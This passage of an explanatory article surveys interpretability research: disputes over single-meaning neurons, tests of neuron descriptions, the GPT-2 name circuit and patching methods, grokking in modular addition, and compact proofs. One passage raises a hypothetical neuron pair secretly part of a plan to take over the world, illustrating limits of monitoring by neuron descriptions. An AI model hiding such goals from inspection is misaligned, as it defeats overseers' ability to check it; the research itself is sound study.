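Cammarata acknowledges much of this, writing that the share depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as "one thing". For example, a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. When he looked closely at small samples and kept to strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have left out the single score, but early readers wanted a rough number. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks the work is good but the excitement around it overdone, makes the same point about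 the headline comparison, saying that the rise in interpretability from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

### What the critics replied

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Whether the "do it yourself" neuron has a single meaning depends on the definition. Cammarata counts it as one job with offshoots, but someone using it to monitor a model could not tell from a high activation alone whether the text contained a pair of letters or a remark about home repairs.

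*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the idea of a single-meaning unit is underspecified. Researchers have called a unit single-meaning because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, fits a short description, plays one causal role, or cannot be split into smaller parts by any known method. A unit can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, the V-shape neuron has a short description but detects cats poorly. Whether it plays one causal role depends on what later layers do with its activation, which a collection of images cannot show.

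Nanda's other objection goes further, and as far as the published evidence goes, I think nobody has answered it. He says that even when researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Interactions posed the same problem earlier for words and training images. Describing each neuron separately leaves out interactions, just as scoring each word separately does, and the neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs.

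Other replies were blunter. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Several sceptics said they would wait for the technical paper Cammarata had promised.

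### The technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model from the same family. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so the paper is a fuller statement of the case and not an outside check on it.

Researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. On each run they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations in roughly its top 3% or bottom 3%. These results support describing neurons by their strong activations, but they give weaker support for ignoring the rest, because a weak activation that mattered only in rare situations would barely affect average loss on ordinary text.

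For each of a neuron's strong firings, they then traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used it, and they grouped firings with similar traces into "modes". The grouping therefore depends on what the neuron does in each text, not on whether the texts look alike. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that far outweighed the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest position than the essay's title.

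*NeuronScope* (January 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that neurons do have several meanings, but reaches a similar practice. It breaks a neuron's firings into small conditions, groups them by meaning and describes each group. For example, it might split one neuron's conditions into a group about causation and another about the use of prepositions. A short list of descriptions is less elegant than a single word, but it is reasonable while researchers still disagree about whether neurons have several meanings.

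### Does the neuron stay silent when it should?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description of a neuron as a claim that the neuron fires on all text of the kind described and on no other text. A description is therefore wrong if the neuron doesn't fire on text that fits it, or fires on text that doesn't. Huang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even for the descriptions with the highest scores.

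The way descriptions are scored makes this less surprising. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores by making the descriptions worse. They randomly removed half of the labels marking which inputs contain a concept, or added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones. Many widely used scores hardly changed, but some, including correlation, fell.

For example, if a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, a perfect description fits exactly those 100. A description that is too narrow might fit only 50 of them, and one that is too broad might fit all 100 plus another 100 on which the neuron doesn't fire.

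| Score | Perfect | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting passages on which the neuron fires | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Firings that the description covers | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Passages classified correctly | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Correlation, all 10,000 passages | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Correlation, the 100 firings and 100 random others | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

Each of the first two scores misses one kind of error. Accuracy misses both, because the neuron is silent nearly all the time and almost any description correctly predicts that silence. Correlation detects both errors over the full set. In the last row, the sample is half strong firings and half random text, and the broad description again scores nearly perfectly because only about one in a hundred random passages fits it.

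The 2023 score for GPT-2 XL used a mixed sample of this kind, and Tigges and colleagues used one in part. Their descriptions let a second model judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with random text as the comparison. If a neuron that responds to Colorado were described as responding to "the western United States", the description would probably do well on that test, but a harder test would use passages about Utah as the comparison.

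They also used a test that random text cannot make easy. A model used the descriptions to write new passages, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion word fragments. A wrong description is unlikely to produce such passages, but one that is too narrow still could. For a neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a passage full of references to Colorado would pass the test even if the description left out tornadoes.

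### Does changing the neuron do what the description implies?

Huang and colleagues also tested this by activation patching. If a neuron carries a concept, copying its activation from a text with a different value of that concept should change the output to match. For the GPT-2 XL descriptions, they found little or no such effect, even among those with the highest scores. Other neurons carrying the same concept may be part of the reason. Either way, people could not use the descriptions to work out how to alter the model's behaviour.

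Tigges and colleagues ran a less demanding test and got a better result. They ablated a neuron, which raised the network's loss, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. In the high-activation range, they report that the simulated activations recovered 73% of the loss that a perfect simulation could recover. For example, if a perfect simulation could reduce the loss by 0.008, the simulated activations would reduce it by 0.0058. The result ties the description to something the network uses. However, they tested one neuron at a time in an otherwise intact network, so the errors might not stay small if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons together.

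A description of when a neuron fires may also be the wrong description for this purpose. A neuron in a transformer adds the same list of numbers to the running list every time, scaled by its activation, so one can describe what it adds separately from what sets it off. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic research programme, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" a more likely next word, but its automated description never mentions "John".

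The neuron is polysemantic in its inputs but not in its output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the strongest outside support for Cammarata so far, although his claim was different because his audits looked at what makes neurons fire. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them for concepts related to the fact. This is consistent with the weak effects of changing one neuron in GPT-2 XL.

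In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the model's activations. Pushing the activations along a chosen neuron's output steered the model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

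## A circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 that picks the right name

GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". A circuit is a set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers have tested this circuit more than any other in a language model.

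Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### What an attention head does

At each word, a head computes three lists of numbers from the running list at that position: a query, a key and a value. The query and the keys determine which words the head draws on, and the values determine what it copies from them. The head takes the dot product of the current word's query with the key of each word so far, which gives one score per word, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

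weight on word j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all words so far

The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by one more table of constants, and adds the product to the running list at the current word.

Suppose that at the final "to" a head's score is 3 for "Mary", 1 for the first "John" and very low for everything else. The weights are then e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 for "Mary" and 0.12 for "John", so the head mostly copies information from "Mary". The name circuit depends on earlier heads adjusting such weights by writing information at "to" that changes the query and lowers the score for "John".

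### Activation patching and path patching

The weights show where a head's information comes from, but not whether its output affects the answer. Activation patching tests this with three runs of the model. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first two runs record the model's activations on each prompt. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carries enough information to shift the answer in this context.

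Researchers usually scale the result. The "clean" run is the one with the behaviour of interest, and the "corrupted" run is the one on the altered prompt:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the clean prompt about Mary and John has a logit difference (Mary minus John) of 3.5. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the correct name is "John" and the difference is −3.5. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the difference to −1.4. The recovery score is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3, so this head alone restores 30% of the behaviour. A score of 0 means no effect, 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means the head pushes towards the wrong name.

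Researchers can also reverse the experiment by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see how much of the behaviour disappears. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, treats restoring a clean activation as a test of whether a unit is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it as a test of whether the unit is necessary.

Either kind of patch changes the input to every later unit, so its measured effect combines many routes through the network. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one route, from a sending head to a receiver such as another head's query or the final logits.

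1. They run the model on the original prompt and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and store every head's activation.
2. They run the original prompt again with the sender's activation taken from the three-name prompt. All other heads stay frozen at their original activations, and only the neuron layers recompute. They record what the receiver would now get as input.
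3. They run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of that route.

### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had just found. The table lists the heads roughly in the order the model uses them.

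| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | at the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 4 | at the second "John", attend to "went" |
| Inhibition | 4 | at "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | at "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
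| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition in different ways. Induction heads are best known for continuing repeated sequences by raising the logit of "B" after "A B … A". Here their output instead helps to mark the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

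The inhibition heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' activations from prompts in which one signal or both were reversed. A simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed. With both reversed, the formula predicts a difference of −3.30, and the measured difference was −3.16. The model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is good evidence for the inhibition step, because reversing the signals changed the answer in the predicted direction and by about the predicted amount.

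The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers do the reverse almost as reliably. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

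The account leaves out the neuron layers. The model could still do the task when any single layer except the first was removed, but it failed when all the later layers were removed together.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activations of all other heads with their averages over prompts containing three different names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats.

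Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. The model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's. This test is weak by itself, because a simpler circuit of 13 heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference even though it had no backup or negative name movers.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism destroys the circuit and leaves the model unharmed. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, nearly all of the original 3.56, when they searched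 for the worst set one head at a time. The circuit failed this test, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself would then have an effect. In every case, removing the head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though for some heads not by much more.

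### When removing a head shows little

Wang and colleagues needed the completeness test because removing all three name movers at once unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads then contributed more to the right answer, and the researchers named eight of them backup name movers. They suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, which could teach the model to cope with missing parts.

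Ablation alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of patching differ between its two directions. Restoring the clean activation of one name mover, head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero), raised the logit difference in the corrupted run by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The second number minus the first, −2.281, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network. The formula is the same as for the interaction between two words or two training images, with "clean" in place of "present".

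Other heads, such as the duplicate-token heads, show the opposite pattern. Restoring one in a prompt with no repeated name does almost nothing, because there is no repetition to detect, but corrupting one in the clean prompt makes the model worse at picking the right name. Researchers who only restore heads will miss these, and those who only corrupt heads will underrate the name movers.

Removing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from removing all 144 heads. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is missing.

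Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backup heads do not switch on at all. Instead of deleting two of the name movers, they varied the strength of their signal, λ, from +1 (normal) through 0 (no preference between the names) to −1 (the other name). They then fitted a straight line to each later head's contribution:

contribution = constant + slope × λ

Seven of the ten heads in the later layers followed such a line, all with negative slopes. These heads already counteract the name movers in normal operation, and they do so less when the signal is weaker. Most of the effect came from the negative name mover 10.7. Its slope was −0.89, so its contribution rises by 0.89 as the signal drops from normal to neutral. The slopes of all the heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups add up to only about −0.32.

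Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results agree with this. After the name movers were removed, head 10.7 went from harming the task to helping it. The backup heads 11.2 and 10.2 also responded clearly, but 10.1 and 10.10, which behave like name movers, had about the same effect as before. Among the original eight backup heads, Ahmad and colleagues likewise found the largest slopes for 11.2 and 10.2, and slopes close to zero for 10.1 and 10.10. So "backup" is a poor description of some of these heads, and much of the apparent repair happens because head 10.7 stops harming the task.

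The evidence that the response is exactly linear is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues held back for testing only strengths that lay between those they had fitted, so the results are evidence against a sudden switch but cannot rule out a gentle curve. Their account also explains how the compensation works but not why training produces it.

### How much the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed the circuit's 87% score with small, reasonable changes to the procedure. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used activations from single prompts instead of averages, or ablated heads at every word instead of only where the circuit does not use them. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version that best matched Wang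 and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific words, had a median score well over 100%.

The percentage also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher percentage on the real data when they computed it for each prompt first. They found wide variation between prompts, so the circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

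The altered prompt also affects which heads appear to matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using three new ones, the rank correlation between the two directions of patching rose from 0.51 to 0.92, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name prompts isolates how the model chooses between names, while setting them to zero also tests how it decides that a name should come next.

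Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with statistical tests on six published circuits. The three strict tests were:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
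- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits that researchers had built into small networks by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two, and one for completing Python documentation passed one. The name circuit and GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' minimality result, because Wang's team tested heads rather than connections and could choose the conditions under which each head mattered.

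The circuit did much better when compared with random circuits, matching the model more closely than they did even when they contained 90% of the model's connections. So these heads and connections are clearly special, but they don't fully or tidily explain the behaviour. Even a circuit that passed such tests would not necessarily be the only one that fits.

### Prompts that repeat both names

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. It should therefore fail if both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length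 did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues had used their explanation to predict this weakness, although they admit that someone could have found such simple examples without it.

The algorithm does not explain why the model still got most of these prompts right. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the original circuit on similar prompts of their own.

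| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts that the circuit's own algorithm cannot solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure, which ablates every route outside the original circuit. In that circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the duplicate-token heads, so the extra mentions of "Mary" never reach those heads and the circuit suppresses only "John". In the full model, some of the heads that detect or suppress repetition split their attention between the two repeated names.

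Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on these prompts and found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections, and the new ones needed 10 more for each extra "Mary". The new circuits reproduced a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. They therefore use the same heads as the original circuit but don't follow its three-step algorithm. The model's choice between two repeated names seems to depend partly on their order, because one previous-token head mostly attends to whichever name came first.

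Evidence from other settings mostly supports the original account of the circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and described part of it as a general procedure for copying from a list of options. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders and largely agreed with the original account. It also found small differences between prompts that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary", two cases the original account does not distinguish.

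The circuit is now so well known that it is less useful as a benchmark for automated interpretability, because an AI agent that names the right heads may have recalled them from its training data instead of finding them by experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's stages and specific heads as published results. GPT-5 credits them to Anthropic, although Wang and most of his co-authors worked at Redwood Research.

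### Interactions between heads in a larger model

Butler and colleagues measured interactions between heads directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They explained the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about high-school US history using ProxySPEX, the tree-based search they had applied to words and training images, with heads in place of words. They studied three groups of three layers, one each at the start, middle and end of the network, and set the outputs of randomly chosen heads in one group to zero.

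Butler and colleagues then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep, and checked the accuracy on questions not used in the fit. For all three groups, and at each of three levels of pruning, the model kept more accuracy than when they chose heads using a linear model with one score per head. It also did better than the best of 5,000 random choices. The interactions therefore helped in choosing heads as well as improving the fit.

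Interactions also accounted for a growing share of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Those heads run in parallel and cannot feed one another, so their interactions must arise in later computations that combine their outputs, or in the accuracy measure itself. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so two heads that each add a little to the correct answer's logit will interact whenever both are needed to put that answer ahead. Setting heads to zero may also have exaggerated some of the effects, since Wang and colleagues had found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. The experiment shows that single-head scores are a poor guide to pruning these layers, but it does not identify what the interacting heads compute together.

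## A small network whose whole algorithm was worked out

GPT-2's name circuit explains only part of one of the model's many behaviours. Researchers can explain a network with a single small task more fully, because they can check the explanation on every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and then worked out its algorithm from the weights.

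Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons.

### A delayed jump from memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others, as a network that had only memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

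The delay depends on how the network is trained. With enough training pairs, the losses on seen and unseen pairs fell together. The jump never occurred without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, or some similar constraint.

### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A whole number k, called the frequency, sets the angle between consecutive numbers, which is w = 2πk/113, or k/113 of a full circle. A clock face works the same way modulo 12 with k = 1, so each hour is 30 degrees and 9 + 5 = 2. The algorithm computes this sum in three steps.

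1. Look up the cosine and sine of each angle. For 9 (270 degrees) they are 0 and −1, and for 5 (150 degrees) they are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

   This gives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the angle 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.
3. Score each possible answer c by how well its angle matches:

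   logit of c = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one too high scores about −2, because numbers that are neighbours at k = 1 are far apart on the other circles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

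### Four kinds of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that nearly everything in the network was periodic. The table that turns each number into a list of activations contained only six sizeable frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Attention weights, neuron activations and logits also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. This pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it shows only that the network contains periodic components, not how it combines them to compute an answer.

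The second kind of evidence came from the weights that connect neurons to logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights almost exactly. The neurons' activations along each direction matched the cosine or sine of w(a + b), which step 2 should produce, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained.

Third, they looked at single neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Each of these neurons contributed to the logits only at its own frequency.

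The last kind, ablation, is the most convincing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. Erasing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

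Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

### Progress that the test score did not show

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it in versions of the network saved during training, using two measures. Restricted loss is computed from only the five frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

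| Phase | Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | training loss and excluded loss fell, restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

The network had therefore learned the rotation algorithm well before its test score improved. The score jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which required larger weights than the algorithm did.

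This is a good use of an explanation, because the measures revealed a change that ordinary loss curves missed. But the measures can only be computed after training ends, because they depend on which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and named the rotation algorithm the Clock. Step 2 of the Clock multiplies values from two different inputs. Attention makes this possible because a head multiplies what it copies by a weight that depends on the input. The researchers therefore also trained networks whose attention always weighted a and b equally. These networks also solved the task, but by a method the researchers called the Pizza.

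A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. For 9 + 5 on a clock, the midpoint lies halfway between the centre and 7 o'clock. For 1 + 1 it lies at 1 o'clock, and for 0 + 2 a little inside 1 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 on the clock fall on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock. The network only has to identify the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this without multiplication, using absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The area around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

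The logits differ by one factor:

Clock: logit of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: logit of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 + 5. For 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 it is zero, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. One circle therefore cannot distinguish these sums, although their answers are 0 and 2. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness by cutting trained networks down to a few of their circles. The Pizza network had 33% accuracy with one circle and 91% with three, and it failed at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. The Clock network still had perfect accuracy with three.

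Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention from fixed to fully learned. The networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to mix the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another with the same training data and the same perfect score.

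### How different are they?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the split between Clock and Pizza networks. In the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, they found that the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc of averaged points as in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Another design, which passed the two numbers to the neurons side by side instead of adding them, produced a different shape.

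McCracken and colleagues go further and describe all these networks as versions of one abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network picks the answer they agree on. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies.

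Part of this disagreement is about the level of description. The abstract description applies across networks but does not predict trouble with opposite numbers, whereas the Pizza description does. Yip and colleagues found a further complication in a network with fixed attention. Its main computation was the Pizza, but the Pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for 98%, so someone judging by the outputs alone would have named the wrong algorithm. Each neuron also carried a weaker second frequency, usually twice its main one, which made up for the Pizza's weakness with opposite pairs.

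Large language models might not use circles of this kind for such sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 addition mechanism it uses for ordinary sums.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

When several explanations fit the same network, researchers need a stricter way to choose among them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed turning each explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy. The proof consists of a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and an argument that this number can never be higher than the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot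 of computation, while a program that always returns zero is valid but useless. A good explanation should give a high number with far less computation than checking every input.

They tested this on an even simpler task than modular addition, outputting the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 networks they trained, each with a single attention head and no neuron layer, averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so it mostly copies the largest. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

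A better explanation shortens the proof because one check can then cover many inputs. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers, such as 10, 40, 25, 12. Because the head outputs a weighted average, the network must be right on this list if it is right on the simpler lists that contain only 40, the final 12 and copies of either 10 or 25. The proof then has to cover only lists with at most three different numbers, and it needs no separate calculation for each order. Smaller numbers get less weight, so the proof can be shortened further by treating all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case.

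| Proof | Estimated operations | Proven accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the weights in two parts of the network | 2 million | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues rounded the number of operations to the nearest power of two, so a small reduction in the last row would not show in the table. The true accuracy is the same in every row, but the proven accuracy falls because the shorter proofs rely more on the explanation, which is not exactly right. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, the networks that fitted the simplified picture more closely had higher proven accuracy.

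### Why small errors are so expensive

A proof must assume that the unexplained part of a network takes the most damaging value possible, whereas an ordinary ablation sets it to zero or an average. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects on a logit, each of size 0.01, with no pattern in their signs. They mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.3, but if all the signs agreed, the sum would be 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the omitted effects won't change the network's answer in practice, but the proof fails unless it includes a calculation showing that they cancel. Including that calculation for every unexplained effect makes the proof long again.

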